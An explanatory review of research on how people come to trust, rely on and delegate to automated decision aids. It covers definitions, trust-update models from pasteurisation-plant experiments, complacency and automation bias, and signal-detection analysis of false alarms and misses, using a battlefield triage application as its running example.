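# Human Trust in Automated Decision Aids: Competence, the Cost of Errors, and Shared Values

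## What trust, reliance and delegation mean

An automated decision aid is a system that recommends or makes a decision in a task that a person would otherwise decide alone. Examples include autopilots, hazard warnings, diagnostic software and route planners. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how far people trust such aids, when they follow them, and when they let them make the decision. Most of this research explains people's judgements of an aid by its competence, which covers how good it seems, what mistakes it makes and the consequences of those mistakes. More recently, researchers have asked whether people also care that an aid weighs considerations as they would themselves. Both lines of research rely on a few terms that researchers have often used loosely.

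Suppose a medic with several wounded soldiers has APPRAISE-HRI, an existing Android application for triage. According to the U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, it is the first triage system that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for assessing a trauma patient's risk of severe bleeding. The application receives heart rate and blood pressure from a portable monitor, recalculates the risk every minute and displays one of three levels, with III the highest. According to the product summary at Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, it is meant only to inform the medic and is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment".

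Suppose the screen shows level III for a soldier who is talking and looks well. Trust is an attitude, in this case the medic's belief that the software is usually right about bleeding nobody can see yet. If she puts the soldier on the first helicopter because of the number on the screen, that behaviour is reliance. She may trust the software and still go by her own examination, or doubt it and follow it because her commander told her to. Delegation would mean letting the software assign the helicopter seats itself, so that she no longer chose each time. APPRAISE-HRI has no such authority, so a medic can rely on it heavily without delegating to it.

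Delegation has become more common with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task. It cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The paper adds that users also delegate much of the discretion over how to do a task, because their instructions leave most details open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes responsibility and accountability in the transfer. That definition requires too much for decision aids, because a medic who lets software choose which soldiers to evacuate by helicopter may still have to answer for a soldier left behind.

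### Trust as an attitude and trust as a willingness

Two definitions of trust dominate the literature, one describing a willingness and the other an attitude. The older comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can supervise them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review for designers of automated systems, treats trust as an attitude towards an agent, in which a person who is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome expects the agent to help them reach their goals.

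An attitude is an opinion of the aid, which the medic can hold in a classroom with no patient at risk. Willingness to be vulnerable also depends on what she stands to lose. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) illustrates the difference with a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. On Lee and See's definition, she trusts the system but does not rely on it. If trust is willingness to be vulnerable, her trust is in doubt, because she was unwilling to risk following the system's route. An experimenter who asks for her opinion and one who looks for her readiness to commit would therefore report different levels of trust for the same driver.

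Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two views by treating attitude and willingness as successive stages. A person first forms an attitude to the aid, which they call perceived trustworthiness, and then weighs it against perceived risk, which covers the gains and losses that do not come from the aid, such as the chance of arriving late by the usual road. The willingness results from this weighing. They build on a rule from Mayer and colleagues, who proposed that people compare their trust with the perceived risk and act if the trust is greater. That rule fits poorly with the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness, because a willingness that someone has yet to weigh against the risk looks very much like an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues read it as an attitude, and on that reading the two camps agree on most of the mechanism and differ over which stage to call "trust".

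The two definitions still differ on who or what can be trusted. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to an identifiable party whom the truster sees as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. A formula that turns blood pressure into a risk level is arguably more like the weather than like a colleague. Lee and See let "agent" cover automation as well as people, so their definition is easier to apply to decision aids.

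### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See adopted a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, in this case trust. The attitude guides an intention, which leads to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. For example, the medic believes that the application caught hidden bleeding during training, so she trusts it, plans to evacuate casualties according to its levels, and does so on the day.

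Factors other than trust affect both whether she intends to use the aid and whether she does use it. Her intention also depends on her workload, the effort of setting the aid up, the risk she sees in the situation and her self-confidence, meaning her belief that she can do the task without the aid. She may prefer to assess a single patient herself however good the software is, but rely on it when she has nine, despite her doubts. Even when she intends to use it, she can run out of time if the helicopter lands before she has connected the monitor. Her actions in these cases don't show how much she trusts the software. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that use is a reliable measure of trust only where experimenters have controlled for workload and similar factors.

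Researchers usually obtain a trust rating from a questionnaire, most often the Trust in Automation Scale. As *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) describes it, people score twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable" or "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. The rating is their average score, with scores for the negative statements reversed. To obtain a reliance rate, researchers observe what people do. They typically count how often people accept the aid's advice or change their own answer to match it or, with automated driving, measure how long people leave the automation switched on.

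Trust ratings are closely related to people's stated intentions. McGrath and colleagues gave 270 Americans a short description of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis application that had performed well or badly, and asked whether they would use it. Statistical models that included the trust ratings explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions for all three products. The ratings alone added 24 to 42 percentage points to what the participants' background and the product's performance explained. The link is probably inflated, because participants answered similar-sounding questions about trust and intention in one sitting, about a product they had only read about. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists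 to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, showed them an AI system's advice and let them revise their answers. Doctors who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted this system more and, through that trust, relied more on its advice, as the chain would predict. But the doctors correctly switched to the AI's advice in only about 10% of the cases where they should have.

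How much people rely on a source sometimes doesn't match how much they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI systems but turned to AI more often. The students feared looking foolish in front of a person, and the AI was available at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that people can rely on an aid for reasons unrelated to whether they think it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the simpler case of a person who distrusts a system but has to use it.

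### Trust that fits the aid

Heavy use of an aid is not evidence that the aid deserves it, an established warning that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation when one should use it, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers that could have helped them.

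Misuse and disuse are faults of behaviour. The corresponding faults of attitude are overtrust and distrust, and Lee and See describe them with a further set of terms:

- Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an aid and how much it deserves trust. A medic who expects the application to be right nineteen times in twenty, when it is right fifteen times, is poorly calibrated.
- Resolution is how finely her trust separates better aids from worse ones. It is poor if an application that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time earn almost the same trust from her.
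- Functional specificity is the attachment of trust to particular parts of a system. She has it if she trusts the monitor's pulse reading and doubts the risk level that the software derives from it.
- Temporal specificity is the responsiveness of trust to changes over time. Hers is high if her trust falls when the blood-pressure cuff slips and returns once someone has refitted it.

Calibration alone can be a poor guide. If a medic has the same moderate trust in every reading, that trust may match the readings' average reliability but be too high or too low for nearly every casualty.

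Accurate trust does not guarantee a good decision either. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges her navigation system correctly but follows it when she should not, because she underestimates her own knowledge of the roads. They therefore place the error in her choice, and they judge such choices by comparing what would probably happen with the aid and without it, then asking whether the person took the better course. Measures of appropriate reliance start from much the same comparison, which requires that someone can tell which course was better.

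### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for trusting one party over another to three: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A person devoted to profit at any cost has principles, but few would credit them with integrity. Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any gain to the trusted party. In their example, an employee looking for a mentor may hesitate to confess a mistake to a manager who knows the business thoroughly and deals honestly with everyone but has no particular attachment to her.

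These words do not easily describe machines. Lee and See matched them to three bases of trust from earlier work on automation: performance, process and purpose.

| In a person (Mayer and colleagues) | In automation (Lee and See) | For the triage application |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does | How often soldiers at level III turn out to be bleeding |
| Integrity | Process: how it works | Whether pulse and blood pressure are a sensible basis for the estimate |
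| Benevolence | Purpose: what its designers built it for | Whether they meant it for casualties like these, and to what end |

People also use one basis for trust to draw conclusions about another. A medic who has watched the application perform well may infer that its method is sound, and one who knows what its designers intended may form expectations of its performance before seeing it work.

The translation changed what the terms mean. Integrity had depended partly on whether the truster accepts the other's principles. Process, which replaced it, depends mainly on whether the algorithms suit the situation and the operator can understand them, and an algorithm can meet both conditions while following a priority that the operator rejects. Benevolence, by contrast, moved much closer to the idea of shared values. Mayer and colleagues had meant goodwill towards a particular person, whereas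 Lee and See restated it as the extent to which the trusted party's motives align with the truster's.

Lee and See also listed "value congruence" by name under purpose, taking the phrase from a 1993 paper by the organisational researchers Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth. It was not obvious that the idea belonged there, since Mayer and colleagues had likened it to integrity. Either way, the theory of trust in automation included values in 2004. Lee and See also gave a reason to think values were important. In research on personal relationships, trust based on an understanding of someone's motives had proved less fragile than trust based on reliability alone.

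Yet shared values received little attention. Lee and See treated purpose mainly as the designers' intent and whether anyone had explained it to the operator, partly because automation has no intentions of its own. The twelve statements in the Trust in Automation Scale cover dependability, security, deceptiveness and harm, but none addresses whether the system gives weight to the same things as its user. The closest is the statement that the system has integrity.

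The omission does little damage when the software estimates bleeding, because surgeons will find out whether the soldier was bleeding, and a record of such cases can show how much trust the software deserves. Deciding who should fly out first is different. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios for testing AI systems and describes them as life-and-death situations where there is often no right answer. One medic would send the soldier closest to death, another the one most likely to survive, and a third might favour a member of her own unit. Software that ranked the casualties would also have to apply one of these priorities, and a medic could not tell from its past errors whether that priority matched her own.

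## How trust follows an aid's competence

A medic who opens the triage application for the first time already has expectations of it. She then adjusts her trust as she watches it work, and after a bad mistake her trust may or may not fully recover. Researchers have studied this sequence since the 1980s, mostly in simulated factories, cockpits and cars, where they can make a machine fail at a chosen moment and ask for a trust rating immediately afterwards.

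### Expectations before experience

Before people use an aid, their trust in it depends mostly on their temperament, its reputation and their experience of similar products. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, summarise a 2015 scheme by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that distinguishes a general tendency to trust automation from trust that varies with circumstances, such as workload, and trust learned by using a particular system. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people how accurate they expected an AI assistant to be before they saw it do anything. Those more inclined to trust automation gave higher estimates, as did those who knew more about AI.

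What users hear about an aid beforehand also affects their trust, though findings differ on how. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) reviews several experiments on automated driving. In two of them, drivers who had learned about the system's limits or about critical situations started out with less trust. In a third, a detailed description of the system led drivers to trust it too much. The content of a description probably matters more than its length, since it can either warn people or impress them.

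The most influential account of what happens next is Bonnie Muir's (1987, 1994), which builds on two theories of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had listed three things people expect of each other: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will be competent in their roles, and that they will meet their responsibilities, putting someone else's interests first where duty requires it. John Rempel and colleagues had described trust in close relationships as growing in stages, from predictability (my partner does the same thing each time) to dependability (my partner is a reliable person) and then to faith (my partner will come through in situations we have never faced).

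Muir crossed the two lists. A user may expect competence from a pump because it has behaved predictably so far, because she has concluded that it is a dependable pump, or because she believes it will stay dependable whatever happens. In the formula that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues draw from her work, trust is the sum of a person's expectations of persistence (P), competence (C) and responsibility (R). Muir also suggested a fuller version, with a weight for each expectation and for each way of multiplying them together:

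Trust = B0 + B1·P + B2·C + B3·R + B4·P·C + B5·P·R + B6·C·R + B7·P·C·R

The product terms let the effect of one expectation on trust depend on another. If B6 is large, for example, competence adds much less trust when the user expects no responsibility from the machine. Muir offered this version as a hypothesis and left the weights to be estimated by experiment.

### The pasteurisation plant

Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in Rempel's order, with predictability first and faith last. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested her theory in the experiment that Jieun Lee later reproduced, in which six male engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater, and the milk had to leave the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees, because cooler milk went back to the vat and hotter milk burned.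 The students could set the pump rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray made the pump respond to the requested rate with no error, a constant error or a varying error, and independently varied the error in the pump-rate display in the same three ways. The students rated their trust in the pump and its qualities as they went along.

The students' trust mainly followed how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Varying errors reduced trust more than constant ones, presumably because an operator can allow for a pump that is always wrong by the same amount. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to separate components. Students used the automation they trusted and took over by hand from automation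 they distrusted. They also checked the automation less the more they trusted it.

The stages appeared in the reverse of the predicted order. Early on, a student's faith in the pump was the best guide to his overall trust, followed later by its dependability and finally by its predictability. A plausible reason is that a beginner has seen too little of the pump to know whether it is predictable, so he relies almost entirely on a general opinion of how it will perform.

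This widely cited finding rests on only six students, and it has not replicated. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and ran the experiment twice with Japanese students. In her first study, she could analyse data from nine of the twelve men. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage, explaining between 86% and 92% of the variation, while faith explained between 26% and 69%. In her second study, with engineering students of both sexes, dependability was again the best predictor except at the end of training, when faith was. Competence also fell behind responsibility in the first study, explaining 62% of the variation in overall trust, compared with 76% for responsibility.

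The wording of the questions partly explains this. To measure dependability, Lee asked how far the students could count on the pump to do its job, which is very close to asking whether they trusted it. Her responsibility question asked whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system, which mostly concerns competence rather than duty in Barber's sense. Her results therefore cast much more doubt on the order of the stages than on the link between trust and what a machine appears to do.

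However, an aid's appearance can lead people to trust it more or less than its competence warrants. In Lee's first study, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an erratic one. Errors in the pump's own response had no significant effect on overall trust in either study, although output was lowest when the pump was wrong by a constant amount. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) found something similar in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, in which 80 people searched a screen for odd circles alongside a software partner. The partner reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. People trusted the more capable partners more, but they also gave higher ratings to partners whose movements were easier to follow. One search pattern performed very well because it went straight to each target, but it looked much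 like random wandering.

### The Lee and Moray equation

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray expressed the growth and loss of trust as an equation. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and could control two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. After each trial they rated their trust from 1 to 10. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. Dekarske and colleagues report that a pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another.

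Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, give the coefficients. With the products multiplied out and the random term included, trust on trial t is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t−1) is trust on the previous trial. Slightly more than half of it carries over to the next trial, and only about a tenth is left after four.
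- P is the plant's performance, as a percentage of the best possible. Ten more points of output add 0.62 to trust at once. The small deduction for the previous trial's output offsets part of what T(t−1) has already carried forward.
- F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for a pump that ran 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% away from its setting. A fault costs trust even when output does not suffer, and part of that loss returns on the next trial.
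- The last term, a(t), is random variation.

The equation goes back only one trial because Lee and Moray found that including earlier trials did not improve the fit.

Calculated trust settles at about 9.1 when output is steady at 80% and there are no faults. If the pump then runs 20% off its setting for one trial and output drops to 60%, trust falls to 6.4, then climbs to 8.4, 8.7 and 8.9 over the next three trials. John Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), likewise reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

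If the fault continues and output stays the same, the equation predicts that trust will stay about two points lower. Participants' trust nevertheless began to recover while the fault continued, though not to its earlier level. In the equation, only better performance can produce such a recovery. Participants may have learned to keep production up despite the faulty pump, and so trusted the plant more.

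The equation suits this experiment better than it suits trust in general. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why the influences should add up. Dekarske and colleagues note that Lee and Moray's instructions told participants to assess "the plant's performance" when they rated their trust, which may have tied the ratings to performance from the start. Because the equation is linear, its predictions also have no upper limit. For steady output of 100%, it would predict a trust rating of 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes having to cut off such predictions at the end of the scale.

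A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of studies of trust in robots. The average correlation between trust and the influences researchers measured was 0.26, and experiments that manipulated those influences shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The robot's performance and attributes contributed most. These averages cover influences of every kind, including the user's characteristics and the surroundings, so they only roughly indicate the effect of competence. According to Biswas and colleagues, meta-analyses and reviews agree that perceived accuracy is a primary source of trust and reliance.

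### Losing trust and regaining it

Many experiments have found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Lee and Moray's equation captures only part of this. It includes an extra penalty for a fault, but a ten-point drop in output lowers trust by as much as a ten-point rise increases it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between sets of coefficients, fitted to each person, so that good and bad performance can affect trust by different amounts.

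A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of such an imbalance. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.80. Each success closes 10% of the gap between current trust and 1, and each failure removes 30% of current trust. One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56. Seven successes then raise it to 0.79, so it takes an eighth to bring trust back above 0.80.

The imbalance also affects calibration. If an aid is right 90% of the time and a person follows this rule for long enough, her trust will average 0.75. If failures and successes had each closed 10% of the distance, it would have averaged 0.90, matching the aid's accuracy. She therefore permanently undertrusts a good aid, even though she has seen and remembers every result. She may have good reason to use the aid cautiously if its failures have serious consequences, but that is separate from how often it fails.

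In other models, trust becomes more stable as experience accumulates. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* represents trust as a Beta distribution, which in its simplest form amounts to keeping a tally of successes and failures. If a person's initial expectations are equivalent to eight successes and two failures, her trust is 0.80, and one more failure lowers it to 0.73. After eighty successes and twenty failures, one more failure lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.79. An early failure therefore lowers trust more than a late one, which fits the observation in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that trust stabilizes as people keep working with the same machine.

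Researchers disagree about how fully trust recovers. Lee and Moray's participants did not return to their earlier level of trust. In several more recent studies that Jieun Lee reviews, drivers' trust did return to its earlier level after further driving without errors. In one of them, trust dipped only briefly when the car prompted the driver to take over, then continued to rise. But such a prompt is not really comparable to a pump that fails to follow its settings, because a car that prompts the driver at the right moment has arguably worked as its makers intended.

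When people expect an aid to be nearly perfect, the first error they see can do particular damage to their trust. In three studies that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003 as *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, students used an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain. They first expected the aid to be close to perfect. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless someone had explained why it might err. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite this work as evidence that telling people about an aid's limitations improves the calibration of their trust. The original results support a weaker conclusion. An explanation can make errors seem excusable without helping people judge how often to expect them, and in these studies it increased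 trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people will give up a better forecaster after seeing it err. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Seeing the model make mistakes was a good reason to stop thinking it perfect, but not to switch to a less accurate human.

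### Failures that people do not notice

The opposite mistake is to keep trusting an aid that is failing. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this kind of failure. Complacency means not sufficiently checking automation that seems to be working. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for information and weighing it.

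Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh produced complacency in the laboratory in 1993. Participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the changeable one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught them efficiently regardless of the system's reliability. They were evidently able to notice the malfunctions, but when they had other tasks, they turned their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

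Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999, also in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants without the computer monitored the instruments better than those with it. Those with the computer made what the researchers called errors of omission, missing events that it did not point out, and errors of commission, following wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments they knew to be accurate.

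People abandon good aids after one mistake but also overlook the mistakes of bad ones. Both can happen under the same rule for updating trust, because a failure can lower trust only if someone notices it. The students Muir and Moray studied checked automation less when they trusted it, and the operators in John Lee's thesis monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. People who trust an aid too much are therefore less likely to notice the failures that would lower their trust.

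Suppose, under the illustrative rule from earlier, that the aid is still right 90% of the time, but its user now notices only one failure in five and counts the rest as successes. The aid appears to her to be right 98% of the time, so her trust will average 0.94, which is more than the aid deserves. Her trust averaged 0.75 when she noticed every failure, though she judged errors just as severely then. Mistakes by an aid like the triage application may come to light only after surgeons have examined the soldier, so a medic could trust it too much simply because nobody told her the outcome.

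### One assistant, several tasks

Unlike a pump, an AI assistant can do many different tasks. Biswas and colleagues studied how people judge its accuracy as they move between them. Each participant worked with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to fix its accuracy in each task. Over 7,200 trials in total, participants chose between accepting the AI's output and acting on their own. The researchers call this delegation, but it is closer to reliance because participants made a new choice each time.

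Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task into the next. For every ten points of accuracy they credited to it at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues had expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, since a system that is good at one kind of work may well be somewhat better than average at another. Still, seeing an AI correct commas gives a person little evidence about how well it knows train times.

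Muir and Moray's students, by contrast, did not let their distrust of one component spread to the others. They were trained operators looking at separate machines, whereas an assistant's users type every request into the same box. But distrust can also spread between separate systems, as in research cited by Biswas and colleagues, where one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

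Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating, requires. This seems to conflict with the sharp reactions that Dietvorst and colleagues found. The half rate is an average over many revisions, after successes as well as failures, so it may hide a strong reaction to the occasional conspicuous mistake. The studies also measured different things, and a slight fall in estimated accuracy can be enough to change a choice, especially for someone who was willing to use the aid only because she thought it nearly perfect.

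### When an AI corrects an expert

In many workplaces, the person who receives advice never uses the AI directly. A patient, for example, hears from a doctor who may have consulted a program or been corrected by one. Kim and colleagues studied this arrangement by having 157 people play students planning their courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser worked alone. In others, the adviser asked an AI to check the plan, or the AI monitored the conversation and stepped in automatically. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course, but every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

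Participants trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the same adviser again, although the error had done them no harm. Muir and Moray's students had reacted in much the same way to faults that did not affect the plant's output. The AI, however, gained no trust by catching the mistake. Its involvement made no significant difference to how people distributed their trust, whether the adviser had called on it or it had acted automatically. Trust in the adviser did fall least when the AI monitored automatically, and with only about 26 people in each of six conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of this kind. Participants also could not check the schedules themselves, so they saw the adviser make an error but had less evidence of how hard it was for the AI to correct it.

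## How the kind and cost of errors change reliance

An aid's accuracy, the share of its judgements that are correct, is not enough to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose one wounded soldier in a hundred has hidden bleeding. Software that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of soldiers but would find none of those who were bleeding. Software that raised an alarm for 95% of the bleeding soldiers and 5% of the others would be right only 95% of the time, yet most medics would prefer it, because a missed haemorrhage can kill a soldier, while a false alarm may only waste a seat on the helicopter. A medic deciding how to use the software therefore needs to know how common bleeding is, which errors the software makes and how serious each one is.

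### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how to decide whether something is there when the evidence is unclear. A detector, human or machine, compares a noisy measurement with a threshold and reports a signal if the measurement is higher. It is right when it reports a signal that is there (a hit) or reports nothing when nothing is there (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it fails to report a signal that is there (a miss) or reports one that isn't (a false alarm).

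Signal detection theory describes a detector by its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the detector distinguishes signals from noise. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance, while one that catches 95% of signals and raises false alarms 5% of the time has a d′ of about 3.3. The threshold determines how readily the detector reports a signal. Lowering it produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and only a more sensitive detector can reduce both.

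Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for the best threshold, or optimal criterion. In words, it is:

β* = (odds that nothing is there) × (cost of a needless response ÷ cost of a miss)

Acting is the better choice when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to occur with a signal as without one. The cost of an error is how much more harm it does than the right choice would have done in the same situation. For example, the cost of a needless evacuation is how much more harm it does than leaving the soldier where he is.

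Among 10,000 soldiers, the software described above would raise an alarm for 95 of the 100 who were bleeding and for 495 of the 9,900 who were not. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be true. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and a needless response does 10. Ignoring an alarm then does 16 units of harm on average (16% of 100), while responding does about 8 (84% of 10), so the medic should respond. If a needless response does 30 units of harm, responding does about 25 on average, so she should ignore the alarm. The two choices do equal harm on average when a needless response does about 19 units.

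The formula gives the same answers. The odds that a soldier is not bleeding are 99 to 1, so β* is 9.9 in the first case and 29.7 in the second. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a soldier who is bleeding as for one who is not. Because 19 is above 9.9 but below 29.7, an alarm is enough evidence to act on in the first case but not in the second. So five alarms in six being false is not a sufficient reason to ignore them.

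The medic herself can also examine the soldier. Meyer and Kuchar treat the person and the aid as two detectors, with the person deciding last. She should need less evidence of her own after an alarm and more when there is none. When a needless response costs 30, an alarm lowers the β* for her own evidence from 29.7 to about 1.6, so even a slight sign of bleeding would justify acting. Without an alarm, β* rises to 564, and she would need overwhelming evidence. This calculation assumes that her evidence is independent of the aid's, which would not be true if both relied on the same pulse reading.

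People usually shift their thresholds too little when the odds or costs change, which researchers call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from quality inspection, dental imaging and military target detection. They also calculate that an aid often adds little even if its user weighs its advice perfectly. A person and an aid that each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, and an aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises the person's sensitivity only to 1.08. Someone who relies too heavily on the weaker aid can do worse than they would alone.

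### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to include following an alarm, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's concept.

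An aid's silence can deserve much more trust than its alarms, or the reverse. In the triage example, only 16% of the alarms are true, but the aid is correct about 9,405 of the 9,410 soldiers who set off no alarm. A medic has good reason to check an alarm before acting on it, and almost no reason to look for bleeding when there is no alarm. False alarms are mainly a reason to doubt alarms, while misses are mainly a reason to doubt silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes people's responses to alarms and to silence as "somewhat independent" and explains how to measure each from the threshold a person uses in that case.

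### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether these two responses are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge for system failures. The researchers made the gauge hard to read, and students had to compare its value with a safe range that changed on every trial. One group had no aid, while the other three heard a spoken alert when their aid detected a failure. The students completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure.

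| Aid | Aid's performance | Students' d′ | Average response time | Response time when the aid correctly raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 hits, no errors | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 hits, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 hits, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect. The aid prone to false alarms caught every failure, yet students who used it detected failures significantly less well than students with no aid. They were slow to respond even to true alerts, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still agreed with 35% of the false alerts. Students whose aid was prone to misses overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, but they also reported failures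 on 18% of the trials where it was correctly silent.

The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they followed the target poorly even before anything had happened. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid was prone to misses and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduce only reliance on silence. With seven or eight students in each group, the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. The gauge task provides better evidence that false alarms did more harm.

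The students may have had a good reason to look at the gauge early. The aid prone to false alarms raised an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, so after a few seconds of silence, an alert was usually still to come. Dixon and colleagues considered whether students were preparing for it, but noted that the students did not decide any faster. The researchers also suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so make people distrust the aid in general. For *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

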